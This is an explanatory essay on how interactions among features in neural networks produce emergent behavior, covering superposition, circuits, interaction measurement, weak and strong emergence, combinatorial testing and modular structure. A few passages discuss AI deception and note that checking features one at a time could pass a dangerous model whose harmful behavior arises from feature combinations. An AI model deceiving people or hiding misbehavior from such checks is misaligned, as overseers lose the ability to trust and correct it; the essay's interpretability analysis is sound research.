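# Emergent behavior from feature interactions in neural networks

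## Features, circuits and what counts as an interaction

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by identifying its internal parts and what each part causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the approach as bottom-up because researchers start from small components and build toward an account of the whole, whereas older methods only compare inputs with outputs. The field has had real success with single parts, but some behavior appears only when several parts act at once, and researchers who study the parts one at a time can miss it. Researchers don't yet know how much of a network's behavior arises this way, or whether it could be predicted from the parts.

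### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a series of calculations arranged in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights set during training, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. A forward pass is one complete calculation from input to output.

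Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this calculation in a way that suits reverse engineering. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

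Two kinds of layer contribute to the total. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one token position at a time and applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions through several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. These proportions determine how much information comes from each position. The head uses them to weight the value vectors, which carry the information, and adds up the results.

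Much of the computation in a transformer is addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues show that the output of an attention layer is exactly the sum of what its heads produce separately. Components affect one another in a few identifiable places: the nonlinear function of an MLP layer, the attention pattern (where a query multiplies a key), and a normalization step that the paper mostly sets aside. For a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, they expand the model into a sum of paths from input to output. One path runs straight from embedding to output and captures which token tends to follow which. The others run through one head each and adjust the odds of the next token given the current token and one earlier token. Elhage and colleagues say a person can study each path independently. This decomposition is for a one-layer model, however, while GPT-3, their example of a large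 model, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs.

### Features and superposition

Neurons are often bad units to study, even though they seem like the natural ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron like this, which responds to several different features, is called polysemantic. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections between features, which nobody can consider separately.

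Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, meaning a fixed ratio among neurons' activity levels, that represents one recognizable property of the input or the planned output, such as a curve at a certain angle or a rhyme word still to come. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field uses the word for both the internal direction and the property it represents. The first sense matters for interactions because an experimenter can switch off the direction.

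A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress many artificial features into a narrow layer and then recover them. The networks used superposition when the features were rarely active. Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others appear faintly active. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had seen something similar in InceptionV1, where a clean car detector in one layer feeds a feature spread over several neurons in the next, most of which seem to detect mainly dogs.

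*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A single number h stores two on-or-off features, the first by adding 1 and the second by subtracting 1. When only one feature is on, ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) recovers the second without error. When both are on, h is zero and the readout shows neither. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand inputs when p is one percent. Three features at 120-degree angles in a plane behave similarly. A ReLU readout recovers each one exactly, at any strength, when it is on alone. But all three at equal strength cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one with no features on. Testing the features one at a time would find no errors in either example.

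The feature directions in a real network aren't known in advance, so researchers train auxiliary networks to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder approximates an MLP layer's computation, using sparse features in place of neurons. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single set of features, which suits features that persist from layer to layer. It is still unclear how far to trust the resulting dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

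### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that carry out one identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a circuit that detects dog heads, with separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads over several layers. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later set of neurons responds to heads facing either way.

Circuits in language models are harder to read directly from the weights, and much recent work analyzes only one prompt at a time. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt in which nodes are active features and edges show the influence of one feature on another. The paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for drawing these graphs from a replacement model, a copy of the network in which interpretable approximations replace some of the original layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025)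 applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promote the answer. There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's activation to see what changes. They used a stronger version, setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal value. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, "Texas" activity fell and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed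 the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input. In a similar experiment, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features identified on a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento.

### From circuits to the whole

*Zoom In*, the founding statement of the program, rests on three explicitly speculative claims: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across different models. The idea that circuits add up to behavior comes later in the essay, separate from these claims, as a hope that "with sufficient effort" researchers could break statements about a model's behavior down into statements about its circuits. Small circuits are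 appealing because claims about them are testable, since anyone who understands one should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. But Olah and colleagues concede that such claims cover far less than the behavior of the model.

Safety work needs claims about all of a model's behavior, such as "a model will never lie", the example Olah (2023) gives in *Interpretability Dreams*. Machine learning normally measures average performance on familiar data, whereas this claim concerns the worst case on data nobody has tried. Olah suggests that a complete set of features would give researchers something to enumerate, which would let them reason about all of the model's behavior at once. However, the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that a model that represents the world will also represent deception, so the presence of a deception-related feature proves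 little. Researchers instead want to show that such features play no part in certain circuits.

If harmful behavior can arise from a combination of features that are each innocuous, then checking every feature in turn will pass a dangerous model. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes a more basic criticism of this enumerate-and-check strategy, arguing that the strong versions of the assumptions behind it are probably false. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, so the two sides may disagree less than the essay's title suggests.

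### The size of an interaction

Take two components A and B, and let f be some measured output, such as the activation of a later neuron or the probability of a word. Write f(A,B) for the output with both components active, f(A) and f(B) for the output with only one active, and f(neither) for the output with both switched off. The interaction effect is

f(A,B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

The interaction between features A and B is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. It is zero when the combined effect of A and B equals the sum of their separate effects.

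A neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where each input is 0 or 1, acts as a logical AND. It outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole effect of turning both inputs on, so someone who tried each input alone would conclude that neither does anything. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues report AND, OR and XOR circuits over high-level visual features in InceptionV1.

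| Computation | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, the neuron above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR (one or the other, but not both) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Readout of the first of two features stored in one number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The OR row shows redundancy. Ablating one component while the other is active leaves the output at 1, so each looks useless when ablated alone. The last row is the example from Shi and colleagues, where the interaction comes from limited storage space and serves no computational purpose. The formula gives −1 in both cases, so its value doesn't distinguish them.

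Interactions can involve more than two components. A neuron computing ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) outputs 1 when all three inputs are 1, but 0 when only one or two of them are 1 and the rest are 0. The order of an interaction is the number of components that must be considered together for the effect to show, which is three here. An experimenter who tested every pair with the remaining input at 0 would find no effect.

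The size of an interaction also depends on the experimenter's choices, starting with the baseline, the value that counts as "switched off". Some ablations set an activation to zero and others set it to its average value. Suppose each input to the AND neuron is on half the time, so its average is 0.5, and we use that as the baseline. With both inputs at 0.5 the output is 0, with one raised to 1 it is 0.5, and with both at 1 it is 1. The interaction is now 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, although the neuron is the same.

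The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose the output is 1 with neither component active, A doubles it, B triples it, and both together multiply it by six. On the raw scale the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. This problem comes up constantly with language models, because their outputs can be measured as probabilities or as log-odds. If a word starts at log-odds of −4 and two components each add 2, the components do not interact on the log-odds scale. But the word's probability rises from about 2 percent to 12 percent with either component alone and to 50 percent with both, an interaction of about 28 percentage points.

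Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves order. The AND neuron with the zero baseline has such an interaction, because three of its four outputs are equal and the fourth is different, and this stays true however the scale is stretched. But a report that two features interact strongly is not very informative unless the reader also knows the baseline and the scale.

### Three different gaps

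People who doubt that understanding the parts is enough to understand the whole may have quite different gaps in mind, which would need different remedies.

The list of features may be incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of 30 million features and still needed "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference between the replacement model and the original. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In their study of rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned end word in about half the poems. They could not tell whether the model had not planned an end word in the others or the dictionary lacked the features for it. A missing feature can produce a surprise that looks from outside just like an interaction, a problem that a better dictionary would reduce.

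Researchers may also have the parts without knowing how they interact. A bigger dictionary does little to help with this, because the connections themselves have to be measured. An attribution graph covers one prompt, but reasoning about the model in general requires the connections between features on all prompts. According to Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a central obstacle to this is interference weights, which are connections that arise because features share space. Avoiding them was their main reason for studying single-prompt graphs. The graphs of Lindsey and colleagues also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining this.

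Finally, researchers might know every feature and connection and still be unable to work out the consequences. Anyone with the weights can run the model on a given prompt, but nobody can run it on every prompt, and the number of possible feature combinations is enormous. (Philosophers would call behavior weakly emergent if one can discover it only by running the system.) Olah raises a related worry, that there may be too many features to understand even after they have all been found, and hopes that they fall into organized families, such as one for "token X in language Y". If the difficulty is the number of combinations, measuring the parts more finely will not remove it. It would help to have a way to predict behavior without checking each combination, or a proof that most combinations do not matter.

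The evidence on these gaps comes from conceptual arguments, counting, scaling curves, statistical measurements and inspecting weights, and from experiments that ablate components, replace whole layers or follow a model through long runs. Geneticists have measured interactions between mutations for much longer, so their work offers a comparison. Researchers can also use coarse-grained theory and formal proofs to learn something about the whole network without tracing every part.

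## Weak and strong emergence in trained networks

A neural network's behavior is strongly emergent if it does not follow, even in principle, from the network's parts and their arrangement. It is weakly emergent if it does follow from them, but in practice one has to run the network to discover it. A network's outputs cannot be strongly emergent. They may well be weakly emergent, although this is harder to establish than it sounds.

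### The case against strong emergence

The British philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic definition of strong emergence in 1925 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*). He called a whole's characteristic properties emergent if nobody could deduce them, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. Broad still thought that the parts completely determine such properties. Similarly, Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the low level.

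A language model's outputs are not strongly emergent. The weights, the prompt and the sampling seed (the number that starts the random choice of tokens) together determine every output, so anyone who has all three can deduce the output by doing the arithmetic. Chalmers lists networks of simple threshold units among systems whose high-level properties are deducible. The only clear case of strong emergence he accepts is consciousness, by which he means what it feels like to be a system. Whether he is right about consciousness has no bearing on which words a model produces.

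The AND neuron from the previous section, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), responds to neither input alone, but its response to both together follows from its formula. Broad's test allows complete knowledge of the parts, which includes that formula, so the neuron is not a counterexample. An experimenter who has only tried the inputs one at a time doesn't have complete knowledge yet.

Some philosophers require more of strong emergence than a failure of deduction. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) discusses Timothy O'Connor's version, in which the whole has a direct influence on its parts that does not come from the parts themselves. In a network, this would mean that the activity of the whole network sometimes makes a neuron output a different value from the one its inputs and weights determine. Bedau finds this influence "uncomfortably like magic", and nobody has observed it in a computer.

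In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) nevertheless argues that networks have emergent abilities that do not reduce to the behavior of single neurons. He grants that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic in theory, but adds that hardware introduces tiny variations in rounding, which could change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. Bedau's framework already covers these variations, because he counts every chance event as an external condition that one must know before deriving the result. Havlík also cites a finding that changing one weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ at the start of training can have the same effect as drawing all the initial weights again at random. Training can therefore easily end in a different network, but that network's outputs still follow from its weights.

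### Behavior that one can find only by running the system

Bedau defines weak emergence for a system of small parts whose states change according to a rule. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, applying the rule step by step.

His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors were alive at the previous step, and a live cell survives if two or three were. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows irregularly under these rules, throws off small moving patterns called gliders, and settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to learn this is to work through the steps. Other facts about Life need no simulation, such as the fact that an empty grid stays empty.

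Researchers can work out some facts about a network without running it. For example, a ReLU neuron will never activate if its weights and bias are all negative and its inputs are never below zero. But to find out whether a model's reply to a given prompt will contain a false statement, they normally have to generate the reply.

Running a model on one prompt is easy, so weak emergence mainly makes it hard to establish claims about every prompt. Bedau points out that no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will ever settle down, because Life patterns can form a universal computer. This proof does not apply to a model with a limited context window and finite numerical precision, because such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, and someone could test them all in principle, though not in practice.

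Sampling is another option. Bedau notes that anyone who runs enough random Life grids can measure how often a glider soon appears, and can state the result as a law without deriving it from the rules. Developers similarly use a sample of prompts to estimate how often a model misbehaves, though they learn little about the worst case this way.

Bedau admits that he has no proof that the R pentomino requires simulation, but he considers the failure of people's searches for a shortcut strong empirical support. To call a network behavior weakly emergent is likewise to claim that no shortcut exists, and interpretability researchers have looked for shortcuts and found a few. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) recounts how Olah's group studied a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 with more than 50,000 parameters and found that its method can be described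 in a few English sentences. One of the researchers then built a curve detector with hand-set weights, which responded to test images very much as the original did. Someone who has read the description can predict a good deal about these neurons without running them.

Chalmers uses "weakly emergent" more loosely, for high-level facts that are unexpected given the low-level rules. In a 1990 note attached to the same text, he calls emergence a psychological property. On that definition, behavior would stop being emergent once people learned to expect it. Bedau's definition suits this question better because it doesn't depend on what anyone knows or expects.

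### Testing a layer for additivity

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt started from the opposite of emergence and asked when a whole is merely the sum of its parts. He gave four conditions, listed in the left column of the table. The mass of a pile of stones meets all of them, however one divides the pile. A property that fails them depends on how the parts are organized, and Wimsatt calls it emergent even if people can explain it completely.

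Whether a ReLU layer passes depends on what counts as the parts. In the middle column, the parts are the layer's neurons and the whole is the layer's total output. In the right column, the parts are the AND neuron's two inputs and the whole is that neuron's output.

| Condition | Neurons in a layer | Inputs to an AND neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts makes no difference | Holds if each neuron keeps its connections | Holds, because the two weights are equal |
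| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Holds: removing a neuron subtracts its contribution | Fails: removing either input abolishes the response |
| Splitting the whole and recombining it makes no difference | Holds: the outputs of two half-layers add up to the total | Fails: the separate responses are 0 and 0, the joint response is 1 |
| The parts neither help nor hinder one another | Holds within the layer | Fails: each input has an effect only when the other is on |

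The layer's output is a sum of its neurons' contributions, but generally not a sum of separate contributions from its input features. The next layer applies another nonlinear function to this total, after which the neurons' contributions no longer simply add up.

The effects of two features on a neuron sometimes simply add. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) and each input is 0 or 1, the sum is always positive, so ReLU never cuts it off. The output is 1 with neither input on, 2 with either one on and 3 with both on, so the interaction is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. The amount of interaction in a trained layer therefore depends on how often real inputs push neurons across their thresholds, which can't be determined from the definition of ReLU alone.

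### Emergence as a simpler description

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the world from them. He concluded that larger scales need their own concepts and laws. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position. Havlík quotes a remark from Anthropic that its researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but not why that arithmetic leads to the behavior they see.

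*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines a system as having emergent properties when a coarse-grained description, with far fewer variables, predicts its behavior and "screens off" the microscopic detail. This means that once the large-scale variables are known, the small-scale ones add nothing useful to the prediction. For example, engineers can use bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without knowing the position and momentum of each molecule.

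This gives "emergent" almost the opposite practical meaning from Bedau's. For Bedau, emergent behavior can't be predicted from the parts by a shortcut, whereas for Krakauer and colleagues, emergence means that a shortcut exists at a higher level. The same thing can be emergent in both senses. One may have to run a Life pattern to learn whether it will produce a glider, but a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so its position after 400 steps is easy to predict if nothing gets in its way. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain combines the two ideas, arguing that a weakly emergent state must be both impossible to derive without simulation and compressible into a shorter description.

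Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which complex behavior can arise. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as fluids and crystals, many nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce structure that no one designed or selected for. Quartz, for example, is piezoelectric because of how its atoms interact. Language models, like brains and economies, are "knowledge-in" systems, which get their structure from a complex environment. For a language model, that environment is a huge body of text, and training adjusts each weight individually. A surprising ability in such a model may have been built up piece by piece from the training data. In the extreme case, the model would have an internal variable for every detail of the world that the text describes, with no coarse-graining.

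For this reason, Krakauer and colleagues do not accept test scores alone as evidence of emergence, even when scores jump suddenly as models grow. They look for a change inside the network that accompanies the new ability and allows a simpler description. One candidate comes from unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image networks. As model size increases, error on new data can fall, rise and fall again, and Guth and Ménard found that the statistics of the learned features change character at the peak. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as an emergent capability.

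Krakauer and colleagues are less sure about OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which is the sort of compressed model they are looking for. But another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that it causes the model's correct predictions. Their standard is demanding but useful, because it specifies what interpretability researchers would have to find.

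### Does interpretability assume emergence away?

Some people in AI safety think interpretability researchers overlook emergent behavior. Weather and markets behave in ways that nobody could see by studying air molecules or traders one at a time, and the same is probably true of a network with billions of parameters. Yet interpretability researchers often study a single circuit, attention head or direction, as if understanding enough of them would eventually explain the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott have made the related complaint that the field is reductionist.

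Kästner and Crook object to an older family of explanation methods, whose "divide-and-conquer" strategy, they argue, fails to show how a system works as a whole. They recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy. One of the older methods, LIME, explains a single classification by fitting a simple linear model that scores the importance of each input feature. This model has no term for interactions between features, so it can't represent an interaction even when the interaction decides the outcome.

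CLIP, a model that matches images with text, illustrates the advantage of looking inside a network. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and a method that highlighted the label as important would not have explained it. Researchers explained it by finding neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

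Kästner and Crook take their model of explanation from biology, where researchers break a function into smaller functions, locate the parts responsible, and then put the system back together to check that the parts produce the behavior when organized in the proposed way. The hand-built curve detector was a test of this last kind. Williams and colleagues likewise say that a mechanism consists of parts organized to produce some phenomenon. They reject the charge of reductionism, arguing that a mechanistic approach need not treat lower levels as more real or important than higher ones.

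This reply is right in principle, because mechanistic explanation allows researchers to study interactions. It gives less reason to think they have studied them enough. Kästner and Crook's main case covers the first five layers of an image classifier, which is very different from a large language model. They acknowledge that some systems are more decomposable than others, and that researchers have to try decomposing a given network to find out how far it can be divided into understandable parts.

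### Does a feature's meaning depend on other features?

All of this assumes that a feature is a stable part with its own meaning. Grindrod (2026) questions this assumption in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. Holism is the view that words have their meanings at least partly through their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together in a high-dimensional space. Sparse autoencoders suggest instead that the meaning of "king" is a sum of features such as *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*.

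Grindrod argues that the success of these sums proves little. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut the sheets into strips, many words would share the same strips and could be rebuilt from them, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. He also examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Four features were noticeably active in one small model, but one of them responded to forms of "grow" and already carried most of the meaning. He concludes that features are not basic ingredients of meaning and belong in the same web of similarities as words. This evidence is fairly impressionistic because it relies on a few samples and on automatically generated labels that he says can be inaccurate.

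Two problems that he takes from the technical literature matter more for interactions. In the first, a small dictionary might have five features, *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have six features, one for each combination of shape and color, and represent it with one. A response specific to blue squares would be an interaction between two features in the small dictionary and the effect of a single feature in the large one. In the second, when a dictionary gains a feature for the name "Lily", its feature for women's names may become one for women's names other than Lily. What a feature stands for can therefore depend on which other features are in the dictionary.

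Grindrod does not test whether a feature's meaning also changes with the other features active at the same moment. The answer depends partly on whether "meaning" includes the feature's effect on the output. A feature's direction stays the same whatever else is active, but its effect can change, as the AND neuron shows. If meaning includes that effect, then meaning can change too.

Researchers have to measure the degree of weak emergence in a trained language model, because it can't be worked out from definitions. Two hypothetical ReLU networks show how much it can vary. In one, every neuron stays above its threshold on every input, so the effects of the inputs simply add up. In the other, the weights implement a good cipher, so changing a single input bit changes about half the output bits, and which ones change depends on all the other inputs. Both networks are deterministic, and neither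 is strongly emergent. A trained language model falls somewhere between them.

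## Counting feature combinations and the modular structure that reduces them

A large dictionary of features has far too many combinations to test exhaustively. The problem is smaller if effects typically require only a few features acting together, or if the network divides into modules that researchers can study separately.

### How many combinations there are

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. A dictionary of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 34 million features form about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs and 6.6 × 10²¹ triples. At one microsecond per test, testing every pair would take about 18 years, and testing every triple would take about 200 million years.

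About 65 percent of these features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so they may not be worth testing. Templeton and colleagues think better training could reduce that share. Without the inactive features, testing every pair would take a little over two years, but testing every triple would still take about 9 million years. These times assume one microsecond per test, which is optimistic because each test requires running the model. The count covers only one layer, treats every feature as either on or off, and ignores attention, where the number of possible paths grows quickly with depth and context length.

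A single token involves far fewer combinations, because fewer than 300 of the features were active on an average token. 300 active features would form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. At the same speed, the pairs would take less than a twentieth of a second and the triples about 4.5 seconds. Sparsity therefore makes low-order interactions on one input manageable, but not interactions of every order, since 300 features have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets.

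Sparsity also limits the set of possible inputs much less, because each input can activate a different set of 300 features. There are roughly 10¹⁶⁴⁵ ways to choose 300 features from 34 million. Most of these sets probably don't correspond to any text, but nobody has listed the ones that do.

A sample of real text covers very little of this space. If every token has 300 active features, 10 million tokens can contain at most 4.5 × 10¹¹ different pairs, which is less than 0.1 percent of the total. For triples, the share is less than one in 100 million. The true coverage must be lower, because common combinations repeat.

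A combination's absence from a sample is also weak evidence that it is too rare to matter. If it does not occur in 10 million independently drawn tokens, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its frequency is about three in 10 million. At that rate, it would occur 300,000 times in a trillion tokens of use.

Rare combinations are also the ones a network is most likely to get wrong. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of active features. More elaborate decoding methods can work with a much narrower layer. If a layer is too narrow for its readout, some combinations will be misread, and training penalizes the most common errors most. The remaining errors should therefore fall mainly on combinations that researchers have never seen.

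### Testing only small combinations

Testing every single feature and every pair can completely miss an interaction among three features, as three-input parity shows. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose each of three inputs is on half the time, independently of the others. Over many runs, the output is 1 half the time, and this stays true if we count only the runs where the first input is on. Even when the first two inputs are both on, the output is 1 half the time, because it depends on the third. No single input or pair carries any information about the output, although the three together determine it.

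Single and pairwise effects measured from an all-off baseline can wrongly predict the output when more inputs are on. Suppose each of three inputs alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and any two together bring it back to 0. The interaction effect for each pair is the output with both on, minus the output with each on alone, plus the baseline output, or 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Adding the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions predicts an output of 3 − 6 = −3 with all three inputs on, but the actual output is 1.

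The same construction works for any number of inputs. For example, parity over ten inputs cannot be detected from records of any nine of them. Mathematics alone therefore cannot determine the order at which it is safe to stop testing, and the choice has to rest on experience with the kind of system in question.

Software engineers have studied how many conditions must hold at once to trigger a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures needed only one condition, and none needed more than six. Among 109 medical-device recalls with enough detail to judge, tests of all pairs of settings could have caught 97 percent of the flaws. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage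 Measurement*, describes a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 meters and its flow was below 2.2 liters per minute. The US standards institute NIST has since examined thousands of failure reports, and its *Our Research Program* still gives six as the maximum.

If failures involve few factors, a fairly small set of tests can catch them, because each test sets every input and so covers many small combinations at once. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which gives 10²⁰ complete settings and 48,450,000 four-way combinations of values. Each test covers 4,845 of those combinations, so 10,000 tests would be enough if no combination were repeated, and about 20,000 are enough in practice. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows a set of 13 tests that covers every three-way combination of ten on/off inputs, while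 exhaustive testing would take 1,024.

These findings are encouraging, but they come from failures that somebody noticed. A fault that needs ten conditions at once will seldom occur or appear in an error report. Kuhn and colleagues also cite tests of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where covering all pairs found more than 80 percent of some types of flaw but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. They warn that testers can't know in advance how many conditions they need to test together, and that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

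For the method to work on neural networks, harmful behavior would have to depend on few features at a time. Experimenters would also need to be able to set features independently, group each feature's possible strengths into a few levels, and recognize failures. The warning about sequences applies to language models too, because they read text in order.

Sparsity also removes most of the savings from testing many combinations at once. For independent switches, the number of tests needed to cover every pair of settings grows only with the logarithm of the number of switches, so fewer than 30 tests could cover 34 million of them. But those tests would each have about half the switches on, while a language model has only about 300 features on per token. Covering every pair with both features on would therefore take at least 13 billion tokens, even if no pair occurred twice. Covering every triple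 with all three features on would take at least 1.5 quadrillion.

Processing thirteen billion tokens is feasible, so the amount of computation doesn't rule out testing pairs. Finding text that activates each pair is harder. An experimenter could instead force the features on directly, but this may put the network into states that no text would produce.

### Nearly decomposable systems

The count would also shrink if most features interacted only with a small group of others. Herbert Simon argued that most complex systems have this kind of structure, and introduced the idea with a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

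Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each. Whenever a customer telephones, they have to stop working, and any unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so a call can undo all his work on it. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he loses only a few parts' worth of work when interrupted.

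If each added part carries a 1 percent chance of interruption, Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes a ten-part subassembly in about nine of every ten. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives a ratio of about 2,000, because Tempus must add 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170. Simon's figure is too high because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and use all ten.

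Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when stable intermediate forms exist, so the complex systems found in nature tend to consist of parts within parts. In many of these systems, parts interact strongly within a module and weakly between modules, a property he called near-decomposability. Each module behaves almost independently over a short time, and modules affect each other over a long time only through aggregate quantities.

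His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Its rooms are well insulated from each other, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The table below covers two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each row gives the weights for computing one cubicle's next temperature from the current temperatures of all four.

| Next temperature of | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
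| A1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| A2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| B2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The large numbers form two square blocks on the diagonal, one for each room, and the small numbers outside them represent the leaks between rooms. Applying these weights repeatedly gives the following temperatures.

| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
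| 0 | 30.00 | 18.00 | 20.00 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 23.98 | 23.86 | 16.12 | 16.04 |
| 10 | 23.27 | 23.27 | 16.73 | 16.73 |
| 35 | 21.97 | 21.97 | 18.03 | 18.03 |
| 100 | 20.53 | 20.53 | 19.47 | 19.47 |
| 200 | 20.07 | 20.07 | 19.93 | 19.93 |

After one step, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough from then on. If we ignore the leaks, we predict that room A stays at 24 degrees and room B at 16. That prediction is off by at most 0.14 degrees after one step, about 2 degrees after 35 steps and almost 4 degrees after 200. Each step shrinks the difference between the rooms by 2 percent, so it halves about every 35 steps. If the leaks were half as large, this would take about twice as long.

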